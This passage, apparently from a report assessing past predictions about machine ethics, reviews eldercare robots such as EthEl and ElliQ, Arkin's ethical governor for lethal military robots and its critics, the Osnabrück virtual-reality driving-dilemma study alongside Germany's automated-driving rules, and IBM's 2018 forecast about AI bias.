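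The Andersons had already defended a narrow approach in *Scientific American*. They wrote that nobody has found a general set of ethical principles that everyone accepts, but that machines usually work in limited settings, and in many of those most ethicists would agree about what is permissible. Where ethicists disagree, the Andersons thought machines should not decide on their own. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) added in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* that people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat people than on how people should treat one another.

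Sharkey and the Andersons disagree about what counts as a moral decision. Sharkey thinks moral competence is needed where the right answer is unclear and someone has to interpret a social situation. A cash machine that pays out the correct amount doesn't need it. By this standard, the Andersons exclude moral decisions when they restrict themselves to cases on which people agree.

Sharkey's standard seems too strict. A nurse who reports a dangerous refusal at the right moment has done something ethically important, even if every colleague would have done the same. Sharkey is more convincing about what the successes imply for harder cases. A robot that handles cases people agree on may be unable to handle disputed ones, and an ordinary day in a care home contains both. The robot would also have to recognise which kind of case it was facing, whereas in MedEthEx people had settled that beforehand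 by choosing the dilemma.

Sharkey advised keeping robots out of roles that need moral understanding, including the care of children and older people. The Andersons had chosen elder care as the place to start.

### What became of the eldercare robot

In 2010, the Andersons imagined a more capable robot called EthEl, short for "ethical elder care". They expected it to need a more complicated principle but the same general approach.

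Franz's *EthEl*, a page from the company whose programming software the Andersons used, quotes Michael Anderson as saying that the work with the Nao robot was preliminary to GenEth, a program that would work out both how to represent an ethical dilemma and the rule for resolving it. When the Andersons compared GenEth's judgements with those of ethicists, the ethicists agreed with it on 123 of 140 questions, or about 88 percent. This is respectable, but the Andersons had meant to stay with matters on which ethicists agree.

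By 2017 the robot had a wider range of actions. Slides by Anderson and Anderson (2017) show it choosing among six: charging, reminding, engaging with the patient, warning, notifying the overseer and looking for a task. It scored each action on seven duties, which now included honouring commitments, staying ready for work and preventing the patient from lying immobile too long. In the slides' example, reminding scores +1 for honouring commitments and every other action scores −1, and the robot applies its principle and selects reminding. The 2018 paper reported versions in both a simulated and a real robot.

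The expectation that the approach would extend to a fuller robot is rated "partly met". The approach was extended from three duties to seven and from one decision to a small daily routine, but there is no sign that a care home ever adopted EthEl or that a company sold it.

Other researchers still write about ethical reasoning as something to be added to care robots. In *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots*, Respess, Blalock and Lobaton describe a pilot study in which 11 older adults and 9 family carers met Sava, a humanoid robot trained for conversation and emotional support. They write that such robots "will need sufficient ethical guidance functions" to handle household chores, medication reminders and safety checks. They propose that a robot weigh a person's character, the action itself and its likely consequences, and turn the result into rules about what is obligatory, permitted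 or forbidden. One of their examples, whether to dispense medicine to a patient who has not asked for it, is close to the Andersons' problem.

A separately developed robot, ElliQ, now does some of EthEl's tasks in people's homes. Intuition Robotics makes it for older people who live alone, and it looks like a desk lamp with a touch screen beside it. According to *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026), it keeps track of medications and can notify a caregiver if the user feels unwell. New York State piloted it in 2022 and Washington State from 2024, and Washington's Medicaid programme began to pay for it in 2026. Two of the paper's seven authors work for the manufacturer, so its favourable tone warrants some caution, but its description of how the product works is useful.

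ElliQ runs on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Its ethical limits come from a persona the company designed and a code of ethics the company wrote for its developers. Under the code, for example, the robot must never pass itself off as human, must limit how often it starts a conversation, and must share data only with the user's explicit permission. If a caregiver suggests a health goal, ElliQ promotes it only after the user agrees. Health professionals can set medication instructions if the user connects them to the robot.

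ElliQ uses consent and fixed limits to resolve much of the conflict between safety and autonomy in advance, whereas Nao computed an answer each time. This puts ElliQ closer to an implicit ethical agent on Moor's scale than to the explicit kind the Andersons wanted to build. No care robot known to be in everyday use by 2026 scores its actions against a list of duties and uses a learned principle to choose among them.

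## Military robots that would obey the laws of war

The US Army was paying for research on when a robot may kill. In 2006 it awarded Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, $290,000 over three years to develop an ethical framework for autonomous robots in battle, according to HistoryNet. In a 2007 report, which Sharkey quotes, Arkin wrote that such robots would not be perfectly ethical, but that he was convinced they could perform "more ethically than human soldiers are capable of".

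### Arkin's six reasons

Arkin took it for granted that wars would continue and that armies would eventually let machines choose and attack targets. He wanted those machines to break the laws of war less often than soldiers do. He set out his reasons most fully in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, an article from 2010:

- A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when a target is uncertain.
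- Engineers will eventually give robots better battlefield sensors than human eyes and ears, such as radar that penetrates walls.
- Engineers can leave out the fear and anger that cloud soldiers' judgement.
- Robots need not suffer from "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress make new information fit what they already believe. This may have contributed to the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the USS Vincennes in 1988.
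- Robots can combine information from many sources much faster than a person can.
- A robot working alongside soldiers could report violations by anyone, and its presence might deter some of them.

To show how low a standard human soldiers set, Arkin cited a 2006 survey of American soldiers and marines in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's office. About 10 percent reported mistreating noncombatants, for instance by hitting them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect.

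These grim figures are about soldiers and don't show how well a robot would do. The point about self-protection is the most persuasive of the six, because a robot with no need to protect itself would lack a real cause of hasty shooting, and this advantage doesn't depend on any invention. But a robot can hold its fire in doubtful cases only if its software can recognize them, and even a robot that never gets angry could mistake a farmer's shovel for a rifle.

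### Eventually, but not soon

Arkin hedged this claim from the start. In the conclusions of the 2007 report, reprinted by Schneier (2008) in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, he called the work "very preliminary" and said it was "too early to tell" whether it would succeed. In notes written before his 2009 book and published by The World (2013), he did not expect anyone to use the results in the near future and said they were for "the so-called war after next". A later essay, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, calls better-than-human compliance with the law "ultimately attainable", but "not soon and not easily". In a 2014 talk to Army researchers, reported by McNally (2014) in *Seeking the ethical robot*, Arkin said there was no way to give such systems human moral reasoning any time soon.

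Arkin seems to have given a date once. In a paper for a United Nations collection, UNODA (2017), he wrote that research on ethical autonomy was still at a very early stage and that its use in battle was "likely a decade or two away", or roughly 2027 to 2037. He was predicting when the technology might be usable, which is a lower standard than outperforming soldiers. By 2020 he was again giving no date. In *The question of autonomous systems is not why but how*, a newspaper opinion piece, he was convinced that robots would "eventually" behave more ethically than soldiers.

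Both the undated claim and the 2017 forecast are still open. Arkin also named a condition under which he would concede the argument, which few others in this record did. He wrote in 2020 that governments should ban the technology if it cannot reduce harm to civilians, and that a moratorium was appropriate until someone had shown it to be safe and effective.

Arkin also limited his claim to robots working beside soldiers on specialised jobs, such as clearing buildings or countering snipers, in all-out war between states and away from large numbers of civilians. But his figures on soldiers' conduct came from Iraq, where troops were fighting insurgents among civilians. Robots used only where he intended would be absent from many of the places where civilians most needed the protection.

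### The ethical governor

Arkin and his students designed a program called the ethical governor, after the device that James Watt used to keep a steam engine at a safe speed. The program sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out. It can block an attack or change how the robot makes it, but it never starts one.

The governor stores its rules as constraints, each with a description in English and a logical formula. Prohibitions come mainly from the laws of war, and obligations come from the rules of engagement, the orders that specify when a force is to use its weapons on a particular mission. For example, the prohibition on attacking cultural property applies when the system has identified the target and the target is close to a cultural landmark.

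For each proposed attack, the program works through these steps:

1. It confirms that a commander has authorised lethal force and that the system has identified the target with enough certainty.
2. It checks every active prohibition. A single violation blocks the attack.
3. It checks whether at least one obligation requires the attack.
4. It estimates the collateral damage and looks for a weapon and a release point that keep it within a set limit.

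If an attack fails a check, the robot does not fire, and the operator can see which constraint stopped it. The third step makes the governor stricter than the law. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) argued that a lethal action must be both permissible and required by the mission.

The limit on collateral damage depends on how important the target is, on a scale from 1 to 5. A target rated 1 justifies no collateral damage, a 2 justifies a low level, a 3 or 4 a medium level, and a 5 a high level. The researchers made up these limits for the prototype, along with the weapon statistics, some of which are shown here:

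| Weapon | Effectiveness against a small convoy | Radius of harm to noncombatants |
|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 1 foot |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 20 feet |
| 500-pound guided bomb | 90% | 2,000 feet |

The program begins with the most effective weapon and searches for the release point that would do the least damage. It tries a weaker weapon only if no release point for the first one is acceptable. It therefore finds the least harmful way to use the most effective weapon that stays within the limit, which may not be the attack that would harm the fewest civilians. The order of the search reflects a choice about how much civilian lives count, which a reader of the rules could easily miss.

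### A funeral, a convoy and a taxi

The team tested the prototype on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone finds enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral, inside a zone where it is allowed to attack. The control software proposes an attack, but the governor blocks the attack because it classes the cemetery as a cultural landmark.

In the other, an enemy convoy has stopped between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. No prohibition rules out an attack in itself, and the rules of engagement require one. The governor rejects a release point from which the bomb would damage the hospital, and searches until it finds one that spares both buildings, though the people in the taxi may still die. The drone is also carrying Hellfire missiles, one of which might have spared the taxi but would have been much less likely to destroy the convoy.

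Arkin wrote in his final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), that the project had completed all its goals. One goal was to survey opinion on lethal robots, which the team did. The other was to embed an ethical code in a robot's controller so that the robot would act consistently with the laws of war. This second goal scores "partly met", because the controller worked only in a simulator and with invented weapon data. The 2007 report also contained a modest promise to develop the design over the next two years using its own test scenarios, which scores "met".

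The simulations could not show whether a robot would recognise a civilian, because the simulated drone had already correctly identified the soldiers and the hospital when the governor started. The researchers acknowledged that accurate identification was a major assumption. Georgia Tech's *Military Robots for the 'War After Next'* (2009) reports that Arkin admitted the technology for distinguishing combatants from noncombatants did not yet exist, though he saw no fundamental obstacle to developing it. Illah Nourbakhsh, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought it would probably be decades before robots understood the world well enough to make such judgements.

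Better cameras would solve only part of the problem of making robots obey the laws of war. In *Robots and respect*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow separates machine perception from the role of context and reasoning in applying the law. A robot might correctly detect a man with a rifle and still be unable to determine whether he is a soldier, a shepherd guarding a flock or a fighter trying to surrender.

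The tests also did not include any soldiers. Arkin's claim is a comparison, so testing it would require putting people and machines in the same situations, with the same information, and counting the errors on each side. The prototype showed that a program can apply a few clear rules to facts it has been given, which was worth showing, though few people had doubted it.

### Matthias's objections

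In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011), the philosopher Andreas Matthias called the governor "dangerously misleading". Arkin does not seem to have answered him directly, but his earlier work with Wagner and Duncan partly addresses the criticism.

Matthias objected that many of the rules are too unclear for a machine. His example, which Sharkey repeats, comes from NATO's operation in Kosovo, where troops could use minimum force against someone who "is about to commit an act which endangers life" if there was no other way to prevent it. To follow that rule, a robot would have to work out what a stranger intends. Arkin largely conceded the difficulty, listing translating battlefield ethics into a form machines can use as one of his "daunting problems".

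Matthias also thought the rules contradicted each other. In a German interview, *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden* (Reisener and Lehr, 2012), he pointed out that the Kosovo rules protected civilian objects but also made enemy aircraft flying in enemy territory a legitimate target, which he took to include civilian planes. This example is weaker, because in the governor a prohibition always overrides an obligation, so the program would not attack an airliner if it had identified it as one.

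He also objected that commanders can override the system, so it should be called an ethical adviser instead of a governor. Arkin and colleagues had included the override deliberately because they thought a robot should always obey the laws of war, but a human might have to break them when facing an imminent catastrophe. The system would warn the commander of the consequences and require the commander to accept responsibility. Before a mission, the operator would also have to read each obligation that authorised lethal force and tick a box to accept it.

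This makes it easier to find out whom to blame afterwards, but it doesn't prevent the act. Matthias's comparison with the steam engine helps explain why. The owner of an engine wants it to run at a safe speed and has no reason to interfere with the governor, but an army that is losing a battle may have a strong reason to loosen its robots' constraints, and it controls the software.

Matthias cared most about soldiers' ability to refuse an immoral order, and he reminded his interviewers of Germans who saved lives by doing so under the Nazis. Arkin and colleagues also asked whether a robot should be able to refuse an unethical order, and their answer was "an unequivocal yes". In Arkin's opinion survey for the Army, 59 percent of respondents agreed.

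The two men meant different things by refusal. The governor blocks an order that breaks one of its stored rules and, unlike soldiers, would do so every time. This offers some protection against a furious sergeant, but the governor cannot reject the rules themselves. If a government wrote an atrocity into the rules of engagement and removed the prohibitions against it, the governor would allow the attack, so it offers very little protection against a criminal state.

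Matthias conceded in the interview that it might be possible to build a machine that behaved better in war than a human if independent people wrote the rules, the public could inspect the code, and a number of other conditions were met. He thought that none of these conditions were met in the real world. On this point, he and Arkin disagreed more about who would be in charge of the machine than about what it could do.

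Another weakness of the governor has become more serious with time. Arkin and colleagues wanted its ethical components to use explicit rules, and excluded neural networks and similar learning methods because operators could not predict or inspect what such a system had learned. But most image recognition now uses trained neural networks, so a modern governor would apply its rules to labels from a system that nobody can fully inspect.

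### Proof as a guarantee

Selmer Bringsjord, a logician at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, put more faith in logic than Arkin did. In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (2006), he, Konstantine Arkoudas and Paul Bello proposed a way to make sure that robots always behave correctly. People would write an ethical code in deontic logic, the logic of what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. A robot would act only when it could prove from the code that the action was permissible, and people could check the proof.

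They illustrated the method with two robots caring for two hospital patients. Depending on the code, a robot may be permitted or forbidden to take one patient off life support so that others can have the organs. The logic shows what follows from each code, and people have to decide which code to install.

A proof of this kind guarantees only that the robot's conclusion follows from the code and the information it has. Suppose the code forbids attacks on hospitals and permits attacks on barracks, and the robot's sensors mislabel a hospital as a barracks. The robot can then produce a valid proof that it may attack. If the code itself were harsh, the robot could also produce valid proofs of harsh conclusions.

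The governor's prototype used simple formulas that a computer can always evaluate quickly. The richer logics that Bringsjord prefers can express much more, including what one person believes about another's intentions, but no procedure is guaranteed to settle every question posed in them, so a robot might still be searching for a proof when it has to act.

The claim that logic can in principle guarantee that a robot with correct information follows a given code is sound for small formal examples. Whether this would make robots ethically correct in practice is still open, because that also depends on perception and the choice of code, which logic does not supply.

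### The Navy's five-year programme

In 2014 the US Office of Naval Research announced $7.5 million in grants over five years for university research on machine ethics in autonomous robots, according to Wikipedia's *Machine ethics*. That was about 26 times what the Army had given Arkin. Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist at Tufts University, led the work with colleagues at Brown University and Rensselaer, including Bringsjord.

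The stated aim was to study "moral competence", which Scheutz described as roughly the ability to learn, reason with, act on and talk about the laws and conventions on which people tend to agree. He presented it as an open question whether machines could have this ability. The Navy was paying for basic research, but a less cautious headline on the news site Defense One said the military was going to build robots that have morals, which would have led readers to expect a product.

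When the programme began, Bringsjord argued that no finite set of rules written in advance could cover every situation, so a robot would need to reason on the spot. He was implicitly criticising systems like Arkin's governor, whose designers had to write every constraint beforehand. He envisaged a very fast ethical check for ordinary decisions and slower, deeper reasoning for hard ones.

The researchers published steadily, and some of their best work was about people. In 2015 Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown, and colleagues reported two online experiments with 316 participants in total. The participants read about a runaway train in a mine that would kill several workers unless someone diverted it towards a single worker. They expected a robot, more than a human, to sacrifice the one worker, and blamed a robot more than a human for not doing so. This matters for any plan to copy human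 morality into a machine, because people may not want a robot to follow the same norms as a person.

In the same year, Gordon Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated a small robot that could refuse instructions. When a person told it to walk forward off the edge of a table, it refused because that was unsafe. After the person promised to catch it, it walked. The robot gave a reason and took new information into account, which are both part of moral competence as Scheutz had defined it. But it took the person's word, so someone could have made it walk off the table by lying.

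In 2017 Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and Bringsjord automated the doctrine of double effect. Under this principle, an action with both good and bad effects can be acceptable if the harm is a side effect, is not the means to the good, and is not out of proportion to it. They tested their program on standard moral dilemmas in simulation and suggested that engineers could add it to other AI systems as a checking layer. Its purpose was close to that of Arkin's governor, but it had a more careful account of intention. Like the governor, it needed another system to describe the situation correctly first.

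Judged as a programme of study, this counts as "met". The Navy did not get a robot with general moral competence, but the announcement had not promised one.

### What reached the battlefield

Arkin's 2017 paper describes a non-military version of the governor for people with early-stage Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. A small humanoid robot intervenes when the relationship between patient and caregiver starts to go wrong, following rules taken from occupational therapy manuals. The paper also describes work at the US Naval Postgraduate School on underwater vehicles that check their missions against ethical constraints and stay out of forbidden areas.

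No military has announced that it uses a weapon with a governor like Arkin's, which would test each attack against a stored version of the laws of war. Weapons that can select and attack targets are common, though. The 2017 paper lists at least 30 countries that had or were developing systems with a human in charge who does not directly control each shot. Many of these systems defend against missiles and aircraft. Their makers and operators keep them within the law mostly by restricting where, when and against what they can fire, which makes them implicit ethical agents at best on Moor's scale.

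Government policy has also focused on people. The US Department of Defense restricted certain classes of autonomous weapon in a November 2012 directive, which Arkin called a "quasi-moratorium". It revised the directive in January 2023 but kept the central requirement that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Under the directive, what counts as "appropriate" depends on the weapon and the circumstances, and a person does not have to approve every shot.

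In 2013 a United Nations investigator, Christof Heyns, called for a moratorium on lethal autonomous robots, and Arkin supported the call. Governments have discussed the subject at the UN since then. In November 2025 a committee of the General Assembly voted 156 to 5 to continue working towards international rules; the United States and Russia voted against. Governments disagree about how much control humans must keep and whether the rules should be binding. A robot's ability to judge for itself has played little part in the debate, and an army can meet a requirement for human judgement without building ethics into the machine.

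## Announcements of 2017 and 2018: cars that decide as people do, and AI free of bias

Designers of self-driving cars also have to decide in advance what a machine should do when someone may die. In July 2017 a press release announced that such cars "may soon" be able to make moral decisions as humans do. It publicised an experiment at Osnabrück University in Germany, where researchers had volunteers drive a virtual car and recorded what and whom they ran over.

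The researchers' paper was more careful than the press release, though not consistently. In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017) wrote that detailed models of human moral thinking were still out of reach, and that their study "does not provide a fleshed-out model for implementation in self-driving cars", but they also called the simple kind of model they had tested "a viable solution for real world applications". They gave no timetable for putting one in a car, so the claim that this would happen "soon" came from the press release.

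By 14 July, *Teaching Self-Driving Cars to Make Ethical Decisions* (Walter, 2017), an article on a trade news site, reported that scientists "may be close to implementing a decision-making feature". Nobody had built such a feature. Walter had some reason to write this, because Peter König, one of the paper's senior authors, had put out a statement that began "Now that we know how to implement human ethical decisions into machines". König added that society still had to decide whether machines should follow moral values at all and, if so, whether they should act just like humans.

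### What the drivers did

The study had 105 participants, mostly university students and visitors to a philosophy conference. Each wore a headset and drove down a suburban street in fog until an obstacle appeared in each lane or, in some trials, in only one. The obstacles were objects, animals, people and groups. Drivers could change lanes with the arrow keys until about 15 metres before impact but could not brake. They had four seconds to choose in some trials and one second in others.

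The researchers then looked for the simplest model that would predict the choices. Their most detailed model had a separate number for each of the 153 possible pairs, so it could represent circular preferences, such as valuing a goat above a boar, a boar above a deer, and a deer above a goat. A simpler model gave each obstacle a single score, its "value of life", and compared the two scores. The simplest model had one score for each of five categories: empty lanes, objects, animals, people, and groups. All three models also had two numbers for lane habits. The table shows how well each model predicted decisions the researchers had not used to fit it.

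| Model | Numbers to fit | Correct with 4 seconds to choose | Correct with 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number per pair | 155 | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| One score per obstacle | 20 | 91.6% | 80.8% |
| One score per category | 7 | 91.2% | 80.5% |

The pair model did slightly worse than the others because it was trained on only about six decisions per pair. The paper's narrower claim, that a single score per obstacle predicts these choices well, is rated "met".

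In the four-second trials, a boy scored 2.76 and a man 2.12. The model converts the gap between two scores, d, into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−d)), so a gap of zero gives 50 percent. Here the gap is 0.64, and the model predicts that drivers will spare the boy 65.5 percent of the time. A carmaker could use this result in two ways, and the data give no reason to prefer either. It could build a car that always spares whoever scores higher, which would hit the man every time, or one that reproduces human behaviour, which would hit the boy in about one case in three.

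The scores were also less trustworthy for choices between people than the overall accuracy suggests. A woman scored 1.79, so the model predicts that a driver choosing between a man and a woman will hit the man 42 percent of the time. Drivers hit the man in four of the five trials that offered this choice. Five trials are weak evidence, but the category model supports the same conclusion, because it treats all single people as equal and was almost exactly as accurate. Most of the models' success seems to have come from predicting that drivers would rather hit an object than an animal, and an animal than a person, an ordering that a programmer could have written down without an experiment.

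The drivers made more mistakes under time pressure. When one lane was empty, those given four seconds hit the lone obstacle in 2.8 percent of trials, presumably by pressing the wrong key, and those given one second hit it in 12 percent. The researchers argued that an algorithm may be preferable to a person for decisions this fast. That is a reasonable argument for letting a computer steer, but it has no bearing on whose life the computer should value more.

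### Why a car should not simply copy them

Drivers with four seconds to choose also tended to stay in their lane. For two obstacles from the same category, the fitted numbers imply a roughly 62 percent chance of staying. This could be moral reluctance to intervene or just inertia. A car that copied the habit would choose between two pedestrians partly based on which lane it was already in. More experiments on drivers could show how strong the habit is, but not whether a car should have it.

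Keeling (2017), a philosopher at the University of Bristol, argued in a commentary on the study that what people do in a collision does not establish what a car ought to do. People facing a crash have no time to think, but the engineers who write the software do, so we can reasonably expect them to make better decisions. Keeling suggested starting instead from one of the best moral theories, such as utilitarianism or contractualism (roughly, the view that right actions follow principles nobody could reasonably reject).

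Sütfeld and colleagues (2018) answered in their *Response* that they had never meant to "unreflectively copy human behavior". They explained that a designer can read every number in such a model and delete those that conflict with the law or with a moral theory. They also pointed out that philosophers have not agreed on the best theory, and that utilitarianism has awkward results too. A car that followed it might steer towards a cyclist wearing a helmet, because the helmet makes that cyclist more likely to survive.

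This is a fair defence of the method, but it gives up the claim that cars would decide as people do. If designers have to choose which human tendencies to keep, the car will decide as its designers think best, with some starting values taken from drivers. Better measurement doesn't change this. In a 2019 follow-up from Osnabrück, *How does the method change what we measure?*, people made broadly the same choices in written questions as in virtual reality. The headset had therefore probably not distorted the results, but this consistency doesn't show that the choices were right.

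### The German rules

The German government had already received advice that ruled out part of the idea. On 20 June 2017, about two weeks before the press release, its transport minister presented 20 rules for automated driving, according to acatech's *BMVI Ethics Commission publishes automated driving guidelines* (2017). Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, chaired the commission that wrote them, and its members included philosophers, lawyers, a bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen.

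The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) agreed with the Osnabrück drivers that a car should damage property or hit an animal rather than injure a person. But where an accident is unavoidable, it strictly prohibited "any distinction based on personal features", including age and gender. It also wrote that nobody can program a car's response to a true dilemma, such as one life against another, in a way that is beyond ethical question. A court can later excuse what a driver did in an emergency, but the commission did not think such a judgement could be turned into a general rule in advance.

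A companion experiment shows that these rules were far from what people do. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017) put 189 people through similar virtual drives and suggested that the results might guide the programming of self-driving cars.

| Choice | What most drivers did | The German rules |
|---|---|---|
| One adult or several, all in the road | Spared the larger group (182 of 189 drivers did so with one against six) | Software may aim to reduce the number of injuries in general, but may not offset one victim against another |
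| A younger person or an older one | Spared the younger | No distinction by age |
| One person on the pavement or several in the road | Drove onto the pavement | Those who create the risk must not sacrifice people who are not involved |
| The driver's own life or a group's | Drove off a cliff if it saved five or more; about half did so to save one | Nobody has a duty to sacrifice themselves |

The drivers' heroism may owe something to the simulation. Some told the researchers afterwards that the car had seemed too slow to kill anyone.

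The commission's position on weighing numbers of lives looks contradictory, and the commission tried to explain it by comparing it to vaccination. A vaccine may harm a few people, but it is in everyone's interest beforehand because nobody knows who will be harmed. Similarly, software that lowers the risk for every road user equally can be acceptable even though someone will eventually be its victim. But the commission rejected deliberately killing an identified bystander to save several others. Its members could not agree on what to do when several people are already in imminent danger and the car can only affect how many die, so they recommended further study.

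On 23 August 2017, the German government adopted an action plan to implement the rules, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving made the ban on weighing personal characteristics binding. A carmaker in Germany could still use a value-of-life model to choose between hitting a dog and hitting a fence, but not between hitting the boy and hitting the man.

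### Whose opinion

Even if carmakers were free to follow public opinion, they would have to choose whose opinion to follow. The Moral Machine, a website built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, showed visitors accident scenarios and asked what the car should do. The scenarios set people against animals, men against women, children against the elderly, and pedestrians who obeyed the signals against those who didn't. Some researchers wanted to use the combined answers to program cars, according to the National Academies' *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*.

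The site collected about 40 million decisions, and the countries fell into three broad cultural groups. The economics blog econlife reports that people in affluent countries with established institutions, such as Finland and Japan, were more likely to condemn a pedestrian who crossed illegally. It also reports that the preference for saving the young was much weaker in the Eastern group than in the Southern one, and that respondents in the East tended to think it wrong to intervene at all.

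An average of these answers would not describe the views of any one country. The visitors had also chosen to take part, so they were not a fair sample even of their own countries. The survey is good evidence that "as humans do" has no single meaning, which is a problem for both the press release and anyone hoping to program cars by vote.

### What the makers of driverless cars say now

Tesla's description of its cars comes closest to the 2017 announcement. The company trains one neural network on examples of human driving to turn camera images into steering and braking. Ashok Elluswamy, its head of AI, presented the system in an October 2025 talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*. Teslarati, a news site that covers the company, quotes Elluswamy as writing that self-driving cars "are constantly subject to mini-trolley problems" and that training on human data gives them values "aligned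 with what humans value". The trolley problem is the philosophers' version of the runaway-train dilemma in Malle's experiments.

Elluswamy's example was a car choosing between driving through a puddle and briefly entering an empty oncoming lane. *Ashok Elluswamy* (2026), a later talk, has a chapter described in its heading as solving the trolley problem, apparently with the same example. A network can learn a lot from the many small trade-offs like this in ordinary driving. But drivers very rarely choose deliberately whom to hit, so ordinary driving is poor evidence of what the network would do if it faced that choice. Keeling's objection also applies, since human drivers speed and follow too closely, and a carmaker has to decide which of their habits the network should learn.

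Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, emphasises how rarely its cars hurt anyone. It reports about 92 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than its benchmark for human drivers, and about 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury. The company has also said it has a plan for when one of its cars kills someone. Streetsblog USA's *The False 'Trolley Problem' At the Heart of the Autonomous Vehicle Debate* (2025) objected that people should be planning for a world in which no car kills anyone.

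When a robotaxi hits someone, the companies tend to present the collision as physically unavoidable. Koopman's *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* discusses two recent examples, including a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in January 2026 and caused a minor injury. Koopman argues that even if a crash is unavoidable in its last second, a careful driver might have prevented it by slowing down earlier. No company operating driverless cars appears to have published a ranking of whom its software would spare.

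### Was it the wrong problem?

Many specialists would say no such ranking is needed. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* argues that the dilemma distracts from the objectives engineers give these systems. A car's software has only probabilistic estimates of its surroundings, and it picks the action with the best expected score. The moral choices therefore lie in how engineers set the score, for example in how much delay they accept to lower the risk to a cyclist. Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023) reports a researcher's view that the existing social contract around driving should apply to automated cars too, and that this would "essentially" solve the trolley problem. The German commission likewise wanted designers to prevent dilemmas from arising.

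A rough calculation shows how much a lower speed can achieve. Suppose a child steps out 15 metres ahead of a car that takes half a second to react and then slows by 8 metres per second every second. At 50 km/h, the car needs about 19 metres to stop, and it hits the child at about 29 km/h. At 30 km/h, it stops in less than 9 metres. The important ethical decision is to choose the lower speed outside a school, which the software can do well before the child appears and without comparing the child with anyone else.

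Sütfeld and colleagues had considered this reply in 2017 and thought it incomplete. A car slow enough to be safe in every conceivable situation would annoy its owner into switching it off, or tempt other drivers into risky overtaking. Even the most cautious car cannot stop a distracted driver from swerving into the wrong lane. And an event that is very unlikely for any one car becomes likely across millions of them.

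Both sides have a point, but the critics of the dilemma are right about priorities. Speed and caution affect far more people than the choice between two victims, and Waymo's record suggests that a company can make driving much safer without announcing an answer to that choice. This doesn't solve the dilemma, because always braking in lane is still a policy about who gets hit, even if nobody at the company thinks of it as one.

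The press release's prediction cannot be scored because it gave no date beyond "soon" and people could disagree about whether it had come true. A supporter could point to Tesla's training on human driving, and a critic could reply that avoiding puddles is not moral judgement.

### IBM's forecast about bias

Each year, IBM's research division published a list called "5 in 5". *Changing the Way the World Works* (Krishna, 2018) introduced the March 2018 list as five technologies expected to "fundamentally reshape business and society" within five years. One concerned bias in AI, where systems treat people unfairly because of characteristics such as race or gender.

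MESA's *IBM Prediction*, an article from a media industry association, quotes the forecast at length. Krishna expected biased AI systems to become much more common, and wrote that "within five years, we will have new solutions" for dealing with them. The accompanying slogan was the stronger claim that AI bias would explode but only unbiased AI would survive.

Journalists reported this in opposite ways. New Atlas' *World's smallest computer and unhackable data top IBM's annual future-tech list* reported a prediction of "unbiased AI" by 2023, and a subheading said AI systems would be free of human biases. E&T Magazine's headline, preserved in RUSI's *AI bias will 'explode' over next five years, IBM predicts* (2018), mentioned only the predicted increase in bias. IBM had encouraged the confusion, and its own staff kept using the slogan, as Nott (2018) did that November in *Engineering bias out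 of AI*, on an IBM site.

The forecast of new solutions scores "met", because it required only that usable tools exist by March 2023. IBM's *Tackling bias in AI* describes AI Fairness 360, a free toolkit with 10 methods for reducing bias and more than 70 ways to measure it. The forecast was easy to meet, since Krishna's post already described a method IBM researchers had developed for reducing bias in training data. The predicted increase in biased systems is harder to judge, because nobody had counted them in 2018.

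For the slogan to come true, biased systems had to disappear from use by 2023, or at least be clearly losing out to fairer ones. Checking this requires a definition of "unbiased", and the many measures in IBM's toolkit can conflict. Suppose 60 of 100 loan applicants in one group would repay, and 30 of 100 in another. A bank with perfect foresight would approve exactly those people. This is fair by one common measure, equal error rates, because the bank makes no mistakes in either group. It is unfair by another, equal approval rates, because the bank approves the first group twice as often as the second. Approving 45 in each group would make the approval rates equal but the error rates unequal, since the bank would turn away 15 people in the first group who would have repaid and lend to 15 in the second who would not.

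IBM's own experts spoke of bias as a continuing problem. In November 2019 Francesca Rossi, who led the company's work on AI ethics, said that addressing bias "is really a process" (Meyer, 2019, *IBM: The Fight Against A.I. Bias Is Never Over*). IBM's *Will AI ever be completely fair* quotes Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, who compared removing bias from systems to a game of whack-a-mole and said that nobody can remove it completely.

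Biased systems did survive. In the best-known measurement, made around the time of the forecast, researchers tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs, one of which was IBM's, misclassified up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men. The Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *The Problem with AI Discrimination* reports that researchers have since repeatedly found AI models discriminating by gender and race, in areas from hiring to healthcare. Lee (2025), writing for the South Korean laboratory LG AI Research, cites the pictures that image generators produce for different occupations as a current example of bias.

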